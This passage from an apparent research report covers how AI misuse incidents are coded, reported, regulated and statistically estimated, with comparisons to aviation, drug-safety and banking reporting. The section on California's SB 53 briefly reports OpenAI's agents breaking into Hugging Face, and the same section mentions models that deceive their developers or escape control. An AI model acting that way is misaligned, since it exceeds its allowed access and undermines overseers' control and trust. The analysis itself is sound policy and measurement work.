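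*The Agent Incident Registry* doesn't report an agreement statistic either. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the existing labels, and people are more likely to accept an answer that is already in front of them.

### Coding by language models

Language models can code thousands of cases for much less than people would charge. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that its language-model classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It gives no figures, and the article describing the test has not yet been published. If the agreement between two experts had an alpha of only 0.67, matching it would not make the classifier very reliable.

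The comparison is also easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose two experts each choose correctly between two labels 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. If the experts' consensus is nearly always right, a model that matches it 82% of the time would pass while making almost twice as many mistakes as either expert.

Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 code all 9,001 of their incidents and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently code a fixed 10% sample. They ran this comparison three times. The paper's main findings concern the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could match to company filings.

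| Field | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Type of risk | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Provider of the AI system | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Where the harm arose | 0.73 to 0.80 |
| Deployer of the AI system | 0.66 to 0.84 |

Under this codebook, someone who uses AI to run a scam for money is a deployer, so the least stable field is one that misuse researchers especially need.

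High agreement between the two models shows that they applied the codebook consistently, but it is weak evidence that their labels are right. Both models come from Anthropic and probably learned from much of the same text. If both tend to treat "purportedly AI-generated" as confirmation that AI was used, they will mislabel the same cases, and each shared mistake will count as agreement.

Comparing the models with a human coder is a better test, because a person is less likely to share the models' habits. Allmendinger and colleagues had a person code 100 incidents, and Opus agreed with that person at a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. This is encouraging, but a single figure for several fields can hide weak agreement on one of them.

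A sample of 100 can also miss rare errors. A mistake that affects 10% of cases will almost certainly appear in it, but one that affects 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 cases. Researchers should add extra cases from rare but important categories, such as attack planning, and human coders should give their own answers before seeing the model's. When Claude does the coding, incidents that involve Anthropic should get extra human checks.

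Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and compared its answers to two questions with those of a human panel. The model differed from the panelists no more than they differed from one another. The researchers treat this only as a sanity check, because they had too few data points for a meaningful statistical test.

Human checks won't reveal a bad rule if the person and the model both follow it. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook, a fake political video counts as malicious use if a campaign, a state or a named group made or spread it. A single fake with no identified source counts as false information, so a video can be left out of the malicious use category just because its maker stayed anonymous. The malicious use category contains 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents, or 43%. That is the closest published figure to a total for AI misuse, but it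 probably leaves out some deliberate fakes.

The same codebook has a separate field for misuse, but the answer depends on what the provider offers the system for. An app sold for making fake nude images could therefore count as being used as intended.

### One standard taxonomy or several?

A taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting cases. If every database used the same one, researchers could pool cases, compare countries and follow trends. People would also find it harder to choose the set that gave the number they wanted.

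A standard taxonomy would not settle every count. The AI Incident Database gives MIT labels for 988 incidents. Of these, 283 are labelled "Malicious Actors & Misuse", 281 have a human as the main cause, and 416 are marked as intentional. The share of misuse could be 29%, 28% or 42%, depending on which field is used to count it. The intentional category is broader partly because it covers deliberate design choices as well as attacks.

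Sidhu and colleagues argue that countries must eventually reconcile their definitions of an incident, because these determine who has a legal duty to report. But they argue that several taxonomies can coexist, because they are used to answer different questions. For example, CSET's taxonomy sorts incidents by harm, while another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, sorts them by technical cause and marks each label as "known" or "potential".

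Fixed categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

The drawback of using several taxonomies is that annotators may not apply each one to every incident. When the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, annotators had applied the technical taxonomy to only 188 of them. With language models, filling such gaps takes much less work, which strengthens the case for using several taxonomies.

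The best compromise is to standardise the facts and let researchers choose their own categories. Every database could record who used which system, against whom and when, and anyone could then apply their own taxonomy to those records. Cybersecurity already does this, with one catalogue for individual vulnerabilities (CVE) and another for types of weakness (CWE). *The Agent Incident Registry* keeps its permanent record numbers separate from its classifications for the same reason.

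### Asking a precise question

Researchers with well-coded data can still disagree if they ask slightly different questions. Mengesha and colleagues' SORT framework addresses this by requiring each question to specify four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to harm), the risk event (the harm to count), and the timeframe (the period covered). A researcher studying voice cloning might ask how many of the adults in Britain (subject) who get a call from a fraudster using a cloned voice (opportunity) lose money (risk event) per calendar year (timeframe).

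An incident can match all parts of the question or only some. If many incidents match partially and few match fully, the question may be too narrow. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods to see whether harm per exposure has changed.

For their question about self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of chatbot conversations in which American users sought support rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while the number with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a harmful response therefore fell from about 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, but the database searches, which found two full matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, could not have shown that the share fell.

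The framework works less well for deliberate harm, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they couldn't classify the trend in either.

### A model record

The example record below is filled in for the invented investment scam. It includes the grades for AI's role and the validity rating derived from sources. Coders should write "unknown" or "not applicable" instead of leaving a field blank.

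| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Record number and codebook version | 0417; version 2.1, 1 December 2026 |
| Unit of count and linked items | Campaign; 40 accounts, 12 videos |
| Did someone deliberately attempt harm? | Yes |
| Did harm follow? | Yes |
| If not, what stopped it? | Not applicable |
| When the harm began | March 2026 (exact day unknown) |
| First public report | 9 June 2026 |
| Place and language | Britain and Ireland; English |
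| Offender | Unidentified group |
| AI system, and whose it was | Video generator, name unknown; owner unknown |
| Victims and losses | 900 people, according to police; amount unknown |
| AI's role | Use: probable. Purpose: imitating a banker. Difference made: possible |
| How the case came to light | Victims complained to police |
| Sources and validity | Police statement, platform's own investigation, 14 articles that repeat the police; rating 2 |
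| Coding | Two people, working independently; they first disagreed on the difference AI made |

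## What makes people and companies report what they know?

People who have the facts needed for a record like the one above often stand to lose by sharing them. In the banker scam, the victims may be embarrassed, the platform would rather not publicize the fraud it missed, and the gang has good reason to keep quiet. Other fields have spent decades trying to get people to report things that could get them into trouble. Their systems differ in who has to report, what protection those people get and who holds the reports, and these differences affect what anyone can learn from the number of reports.

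### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now gets more than 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

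NASA staff remove names before a report goes into the database and send the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it won't impose a fine or suspension as long as the pilot filed within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and had no other violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA passes reports of crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

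NASA warns users that the reports are not a random sample, so they can't show how common a problem is, though they do give a minimum count. If pilots on 900 different flights report straying from their assigned altitude, it happened at least 900 times. The offer of immunity probably also affects which mistakes pilots report, since a pilot who thinks a controller noticed the mistake has more to gain from filing than one who is sure nobody did.

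### When anyone can report

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies have run since 1990, takes reports from anyone. Doctors must report certain reactions and manufacturers must pass on those they hear about, but patients, relatives and lawyers can also file. Nobody has to show that the vaccine caused the problem. Jim Laidler, an anaesthetist, once tested the system by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. VAERS accepted the report, and staff deleted it only after contacting him and getting his permission.

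The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) received roughly 50,000 American reports in 2019 and more than 700,000 in 2021. By then, far more people were getting vaccines, doctors had new duties to report, and the public was watching for side effects. The rise alone is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the vaccines were. The agencies that run VAERS warn users that reports may be incomplete, mistaken or coincidental, and tell them not to calculate rates from the reports. The Food and Drug Administration gives a similar warning about the roughly two million reports it receives on medicines each year, and lists publicity among the factors that affect the number.

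An extreme case of this occurred in New Zealand, where the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid drug, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients in 2007. The authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years, but they received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change. The surge followed newspaper and television coverage, although tests found that the active ingredient was the same (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, *BMJ*, 2009).

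Drug-safety analysts get some use out of such data by comparing reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio asks whether a reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of all other drugs' reports. For AI misuse, it would look like this:

PRR = (share of model A's reports that involve voice cloning) ÷ (the same share for all other models)

Suppose 60 of 300 reports about model A involve voice cloning, compared with 100 of 2,000 for other models. Voice cloning's share of reports is then four times as high for model A (0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4). Analysts can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people use each model, and they often treat a value above 2 as a reason to look closer. But publicity can distort it. If a news story prompts another 100 people to report voice cloning with model A, the ratio doubles to 8 even if the amount of crime hasn't changed.

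### Two million reports and little agreement on what they taught

English health service staff record more than two million patient-safety incidents a year. To measure how much such reporting misses, Sari and colleagues (2007) had reviewers read the case notes of 1,006 admissions to one hospital. The notes and the hospital's own reports together contained 324 incidents, of which staff had reported 54 (17%). The notes showed that patients were harmed in 110 of the admissions, and the reporting system had captured six of these.

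American hospitals did no better. In 2012 a federal inspector general estimated that their reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed older patients on Medicare, mostly because staff didn't think the events needed reporting.

The health service warns against treating a high number of reports as a sign of a dangerous hospital, because it may mean that staff are more willing to speak up. Reporting has led to national alerts about particular drugs and devices, but whether it makes patients safer is disputed. Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both aviation and medicine, argued in 2016 that hospitals had copied aviation's collection of reports but neglected the investigations that make them useful. CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* praises transport's independent investigation boards and faults voluntary reporting in health care for missing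 incidents and producing data that analysts can't compare. It recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting for AI, with a separate agency to investigate incidents.

The case-note study is worth copying, even for people who doubt the value of hospital reporting. An auditor could review a random sample of the accounts an AI company has flagged, decide which involved misuse, and count how many of those the company had reported to anyone.

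### Shared codes and confirmed cases

Cybersecurity companies pool data on incidents without handing over their case files. Contributors code their own confidential cases using VERIS, a vocabulary created by the telecoms company Verizon, and share the codes. The codes record who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and how. Verizon's 2025 report covered 22,052 incidents, of which 12,195 were confirmed data breaches. Volunteers use the same vocabulary for the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of more than 8,000 incidents drawn mostly from news and official notices.

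Verizon acknowledges that its contributors aren't a random sample of the world's organisations. The community database leans heavily towards American health care, because US law requires hospitals to disclose breaches that other businesses can keep private.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is much stricter about what it counts. Its Incident and Trafficking Database covers nuclear and other radioactive material that people have stolen, lost or handled illegally, and a case enters only when a state confirms it. If agency staff see a press report, they ask the government concerned to confirm it. States confirmed 4,390 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2024. The agency classed only 353 of these as confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use. In the rest, either the intent was unknown or there was no connection to trafficking or malicious use.

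Confirmation removes most hoaxes, but participation is voluntary, as the IAEA points out, and a state can leave out a case that embarrasses it. A country that puts more radiation detectors at its ports will also report more incidents, and outsiders see little beyond the totals.

| System | Who reports | Protection | Who holds the data | What the counts can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (NASA) | Volunteers who work in aviation | Names removed; no FAA penalty for most honest mistakes | An agency that can't punish | Minimum numbers; causes of mistakes |
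| Vaccines and drugs | Anyone; manufacturers must | Patients' names kept private | Regulators | Early warnings to investigate |
| English hospitals | Staff | Varies by hospital | National health service | Local problems; national alerts |
| VERIS | Companies and volunteers | Only codes shared; names withheld in Verizon's report | Verizon; public website | Patterns within the sample |
| IAEA | States | Details kept from the public | IAEA and member states | Confirmed cases, not trends in smuggling |

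### Misusers don't report themselves

A pilot who makes an honest mistake usually wants other pilots to avoid it, but a fraudster wants his method to keep working, so a promise of confidentiality won't persuade him to report it. NASA's reporting scheme wouldn't protect him anyway, because it excludes deliberate violations and crimes. He may also read what investigators publish and change his method, whereas a hazard such as a confusing approach chart stays the same until somebody fixes it.

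AI companies are in the pilot's position only when they report their own failures, as with the misconfigured test in Incident 1627. With misuse, they are more like a bank that notices a customer laundering money. American financial firms must report suspicious transactions, may not tip off the customer, and are legally protected if the customer sues them for reporting. They filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year. That number partly reflects banks' fear of penalties, because a bank can face a heavy penalty for missing a case but almost none for filing a useless report, so it files when in doubt.

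American law similarly requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find, and limits their liability for doing so. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline for the first half of 2026. OpenAI decides for itself whom to report for threats of violence, and it made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). These numbers don't establish which harm is more common, but the legal duty probably accounts for part of the gap between them.

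### The flagged account in British Columbia

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

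OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the shooter's account and human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a referral to police. Based on what it could see at the time, the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral. O'Leary said OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time, and would now refer the same account. She also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

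Victims' families, survivors, the school district and the province have sued OpenAI. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that some of the suits allege the company's global affairs team blocked the recommendation, which OpenAI denies. No court has tested these claims, and the letter doesn't settle them because it describes the company's decision but not whether the reviewers agreed with it.

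OpenAI asked a federal judge in California on 18 November to dismiss all 41 suits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. One plaintiff, whose wife was killed, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. The plaintiff says ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

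The company also wants the shooter's chats kept sealed. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that it had already refused to give them to the provincial government. Researchers know that she had conversations about gun violence, but without the chats they don't know whether ChatGPT helped her plan anything. On the scale for AI's role, both the use of AI in the attack and the difference it made are rated "pending" while the lawsuits continue. If the judge dismisses the suits and the chats stay sealed, both ratings may become "unassessable".

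The case also shows why a company might prefer not to look for misuse. The plaintiffs' strongest allegations rest on what OpenAI's reviewers saw and recommended, and they would have had a weaker case against a company that never reviewed the account. Liability for ignoring a warning could therefore discourage firms from searching for warnings or writing them down. It could equally push them to call the police more often. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the law also penalises a failure to look. A sensible compromise would protect companies from liability for reporting, as banking law does, but leave them liable for what they did or failed to do about the threat.

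More referrals will not necessarily mean that more people are planning violence. OpenAI's figure of 200 came without a baseline, and the company had changed its criteria, so a rise would be as hard to interpret as the Global Terrorism Database's jump in 2012. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year. This could help, because judging the same messages under the old and new criteria would show how many extra referrals the change alone produces. The regular reports OpenAI has promised from early 2027 would be much more useful if they gave the number of accounts flagged, reviewed and referred, and what the police found.

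### What AI companies must report by law

| Law | Position in December 2026 | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules start | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
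| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, as in California | 72 hours |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds that Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting.

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The rules would then apply from December 2027 for most of these systems and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. High-risk systems are those used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so even after the delay Article 73 would not cover most misuse of ordinary chatbots and video generators.

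The EU reporting duty for general-purpose models covers more. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. A large fraud could qualify, and so could a killing that someone planned with a chatbot. Blocked attempts mostly don't qualify, because the definition requires harm that has already happened.

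The European Commission's draft reporting forms suit malfunctions better than crimes. Sidhu and colleagues note that the forms include questions about what went wrong with the system, and that the questions about who was affected focus on users. In a cloned-voice scam, the system may have worked perfectly, the user is the criminal, and the victim may never have used the product.

California's definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk"; theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury; loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A bill analysis for the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The misuse that counts as catastrophic risk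 is mainly expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

Almost every case of misuse described so far falls below this bar. The Tumbler Ridge shooting falls below it because it killed eight people. The theft from Binance in late October 2026 was far above $1 billion (The Record put it at about $6.3 billion), but hackers who hijack a tool and direct it themselves are arguably providing the human oversight that takes it outside the definition. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. In effect, the developer has to judge uplift before deciding whether to report, and a low estimate means it does not have to report.

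California's AI safety law, SB 53, faced an early test when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was misbehaviour rather than misuse. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that included wider incident reporting, but these are not yet law.

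No report made under any of these laws seems to have become public. California's emergency services office (Cal OES) runs a confidential portal for developers and the public, but its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page gives no count of reports. The statute, as reproduced on Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public records requests and requires an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from 1 January 2027. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and says California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Because the reporting threshold is so high, the first summary may contain very few cases or none. A count of zero would mean that no developer reported a catastrophe, and would give almost no information about fraud, harassment or ordinary hacking.

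### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees can reveal what a company decided not to report. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who report certain dangers or violations, requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, and lets successful whistleblowers recover their lawyers' fees, according to the National Law Review. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must be reporting a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act.

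Suppose a reviewer at an AI company thinks one user is about to attack a school, and her managers refuse to call the police. The expected death toll is far below 50, so SB 53 probably doesn't protect her if she tells someone outside the company. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, but if OpenAI is right that companies have no duty to warn, her managers have broken no law. She would also be disclosing a user's private messages. A protection limited to reporting threats to life to the police would cover her without encouraging staff to leak conversations to the press.

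The EU offers whistleblowers somewhat more, although there too they must have a breach to report. Its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025.

Money can also encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties in large cases. It received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. A reward scheme for AI misuse might well uncover important cases, but the number of tips it received each year would be nearly useless as a measure of harm.

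### Who should see what?

Open records let outsiders check a claim, find duplicates and correct mistakes. They can also expose victims a second time. A teenager whose classmates made a fake nude image of her may be easy to identify from her age, her town and the month of the incident, even if the record omits her name. One safeguard is k-anonymity, which requires every published combination of identifying details to match at least k records. With k set at five, a database might have to replace the town with a region and the month with a year. That protects her but would also hide a local cluster of cases that a researcher might want to find.

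Publicity might also inspire other attackers, although the evidence is mixed. Towers and colleagues (2015) found that an American mass killing with firearms raised the chance of another for about 13 days, but Lankford and Tomek (2018) found no significant contagion in a similar period. Researchers lose little by leaving attackers' names and statements out of a public dataset, so this is a reasonable precaution even if the effect is small.

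Technical detail is harder to withhold because defenders want to know exactly how someone got past a safeguard, though other offenders want to know this too. The public record can state which kind of safeguard failed and whether the developer has fixed it, while the wording that got past it is shared only with people who need it.

Access to the archive should therefore be tiered. Anyone could see the coded fields, the grades for AI's role and the validity rating. Approved researchers could read redacted conversations and source documents on a secure system, and auditors could check the full logs. Someone other than the company should approve the researchers, because a company could shut out its critics. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators already approve the researchers who get access to very large online platforms' internal data. But NASA's experience suggests that people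 report more freely to a body that can't punish them, which is an argument against leaving the whole archive with a regulator.

Companies need a faster way to share information about misuse with each other, because someone banned from one chatbot can open an account with another within minutes. Technology companies have shared digital fingerprints of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism since 2017. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, signed an agreement to share information on threats and vulnerabilities. If companies also gave each shared case a common number, researchers could avoid counting one offender who used three models as three offenders.

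A mistaken flag can spread between companies as easily as a correct one. OpenAI's reviewers had the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations, and the company still judged her wrongly by its own later standard. Another company that received only a flag saying "violence" would know much less and might ban a crime novelist. A shared flag should therefore state what the evidence was and who reviewed it, expire after a set time, and come with a way for the user to appeal. Amazon's retraction of more than a million reports to NCMEC is a good reason to plan from the start how to notify every company that received a mistaken flag.

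## How can incomplete counts support a risk estimate?

Suppose a database lists 100 voice-cloning scams one year and 200 the next. The number of cases in any record depends on three things:

recorded cases = exposure × harm per exposure × capture probability

The count of recorded incidents depends on exposure (the number of chances for the harm to happen, such as the number of scam calls), the success rate, and the capture probability (the chance that an incident is recorded). A change in any one of these could double the count, and they can also move in opposite directions. If calls rose 2.5-fold, their success rate halved and the capture probability rose by 60%, the count would still double (2.5 × 0.5 × 1.6 = 2), even though each call had become less dangerous.

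A low capture probability doesn't distort a trend if it stays constant, but a change in it can be mistaken for a change in crime.

### Divided by what?

Dividing incident counts by a good measure of use can reverse a conclusion drawn from the counts alone. Mengesha and colleagues give an example involving accidents rather than misuse. American companies must report certain crashes involving self-driving cars, and the number of reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the estimated distance the cars drove rose from 57 million miles to 187 million, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about nine to about five.

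Researchers who study AI misuse have several denominators to choose from, but none works as well as miles.

| Denominator | What the rate would show | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Users of AI | Misuse per million users | Millions of new harmless users lower the rate even if crime is constant; nobody counts users of private models |
| Conversations | Misuse per million conversations | One session with an agent may do the work of hundreds of chats; companies seldom publish totals |
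| Attempts | Share of attempts that succeed | Offenders don't declare them, and blocked ones stay in company logs |
| All crimes of the same type | Share that involve AI | Victims and police often can't tell; the share falls if ordinary crime rises |
| People who could be targeted | Risk per person | Hardly changes from year to year, so it can't show how many people offenders approached |

Online investment scams illustrate the last fault. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Dividing by the number of American adults who use the internet doesn't change this 50% rise, because that number has been stable at roughly 249 million since 2023. The useful denominator would be the number of times a fraudster approached someone with a fake video or voice, but nobody has that figure.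 If approaches tripled while victims rose by half, each approach became half as likely to succeed. The researchers suspect that approaches grew faster than losses, but they rightly left the trend unclassified because their main evidence was security companies' statistics about other kinds of deepfake.

Sometimes it is unclear even whether the numerator is rising or falling. Mengesha and colleagues also tried to find out whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were causing more data breaches. In Verizon's data, breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 between one reporting year and the next, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of the firm was unknown in about 70% of cases in both years, so the apparent fall at large firms could easily be noise.

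Errors in either the harm estimate or the exposure estimate also affect the rate. The same researchers' estimates for chatbots and self-harm seemed to show a large fall in the share of harmful responses. But when they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they gave only 59% of the weight to an improving trend, with 32% going to "unclassifiable" and 10% to a worsening trend.

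### Weighting the cases that got through

If researchers know how likely a database is to capture each type of event, they can correct for the missing ones. Each recorded event stands for itself and for the similar events that went unrecorded, so its weight is one divided by its capture probability:

estimated total = sum over types of (recorded events ÷ capture probability)

The comparison with police files in Andhra Pradesh provides such probabilities. WITS, the American government's news-based database, captured 51.8% of fatal attacks and 19.3% of non-fatal ones. A fatal attack in WITS therefore gets a weight of 1.93 and a non-fatal one a weight of 5.18. Suppose that WITS lists 100 attacks in a neighbouring state, 60 of them fatal. (These two numbers are invented.)

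| | Recorded | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal attacks | 60 | 1.93 | 116 |
| Non-fatal attacks | 40 | 5.18 | 207 |
| All attacks | 100 | | 323 |
| Fatal share | 60% | | 36% |

The correction more than triples the total and changes the typical attack from a killing to something less deadly. It is valid only if WITS covered the neighbouring state as well as it covered Andhra Pradesh.

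The yearly figures from Behlendorf and colleagues can be used to test that kind of assumption. In 2005, WITS captured 37% of the attacks in the police files. Applying that rate to the 36 matched attacks for 2007 gives an estimate of 97, close to the 98 that police recorded. For 2006, the same method gives an estimate of 48 from 18 matched attacks, but police recorded 144 because WITS captured only 13% that year. The WITS data alone would not have revealed this drop. Researchers should therefore report the date of each capture probability and measure it again whenever a database changes its sources or staff.

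Weighted estimates are also unstable when the probability of capture is very low. The Global Terrorism Database captured seven of the 497 non-fatal attacks, so each captured attack gets a weight of 71, and one extra news report would add 71 attacks to the estimate. And weighting can't account for a type of event that a database never captures. None of the three databases recorded any of the nine attacks on telephone equipment, so the weighted estimate for those attacks would be zero.

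Nobody has measured what share of AI misuse incidents databases capture, so for now a risk estimate should assume a range. If a database holds 40 AI-written scams and captures between 0.2% and 2% of all such scams, the true number is between 2,000 and 20,000. That range is too wide to show a trend, but it would rule out a claim that such scams are rare.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Researchers can do the same with two lists of incidents. If the first list has n1 cases, the second has n2, and m cases appear on both, then the total is roughly:

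N ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m

The share of the second list that also appears on the first, m ÷ n2, is an estimate of the share of all cases that the first list captures. This holds only if appearing on one list makes a case no more or less likely to appear on the other.

The Indian data do not meet that condition. Among the attacks in the police files, WITS recorded 256 and SATP, compiled in New Delhi from regional news, recorded 174. Behlendorf and colleagues don't report how many attacks appeared in both, but their other totals give a range. The three databases together held 293 of the attacks, and at most 19 of those were only in the Global Terrorism Database. WITS and SATP together therefore held between 274 and 293, so between 137 and 156 attacks appeared in both (256 + 174 = 430, minus 293 or 274).

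The estimated total is 256 × 174 ÷ 137 = 325 attacks if the overlap is 137, and 286 if it is 156. The police had recorded 806. An analyst without the police files would have concluded that the databases had found nearly every attack, when they had found 36%.

The estimate was so low because the two lists overlapped far more than independent lists would. If WITS and SATP had each drawn independently from the 806 attacks, about 55 would have appeared in both. Part of the excess arose because both databases were more likely to include fatal attacks. Repeating the calculation separately for fatal and non-fatal attacks raises the expected overlap to about 74, still little more than half the actual number. The rest must come from other features that made attacks newsworthy and from shared sources, since WITS drew on SATP for part of the period. The coders may also have added a little to the overlap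 by being generous in declaring matches.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on published news, so they tend to include the same incidents, and a total estimated from their overlap would be too low. A bank's fraud files would make a much better second list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one country a news-based database has 200 cloned-voice scams, banks have 500, and ten appear in both. The estimated total is 200 × 500 ÷ 10 = 10,000. If the banks' press offices had told reporters about some of their cases, the overlap might be 40, and the estimate would drop to 2,500.

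Errors can also make the estimate too high. If coders fail to recognise half of the shared cases because the bank's file gives a different date from the newspaper, the estimate doubles. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them, but adding lists doesn't help count scams that victims never noticed.

### What zero cases can show

Some kinds of misuse may not appear in a record at all. That doesn't mean that the rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can be. If misuse occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

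upper limit on p, at 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n

If auditors read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations with a chatbot and find no attack planning, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 involves it. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the sample size. For a service that handles a billion conversations a week, that limit still allows up to 100,000 cases a week, so an audit that finds nothing can be much less reassuring than it sounds.

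The rule assumes that the auditors would recognise every case. If they would recognise only a share s, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). If they would recognise half, the limit doubles to one in 5,000, or 200,000 conversations a week. If they could never recognise attack planning, because users disguise it completely, the audit would set no limit.

Auditors can estimate s by mixing known examples into the sample. If they find 45 of 50, the estimate is 90%, but with so few examples the true figure could be as low as about 78%, so the cautious choice is to use 78%. Planted examples are also probably easier to spot than the work of someone trying to hide. A company also can't assume that it searched everything, since Anthropic's first search of its evaluation logs missed a set of transcripts that contained an intrusion.

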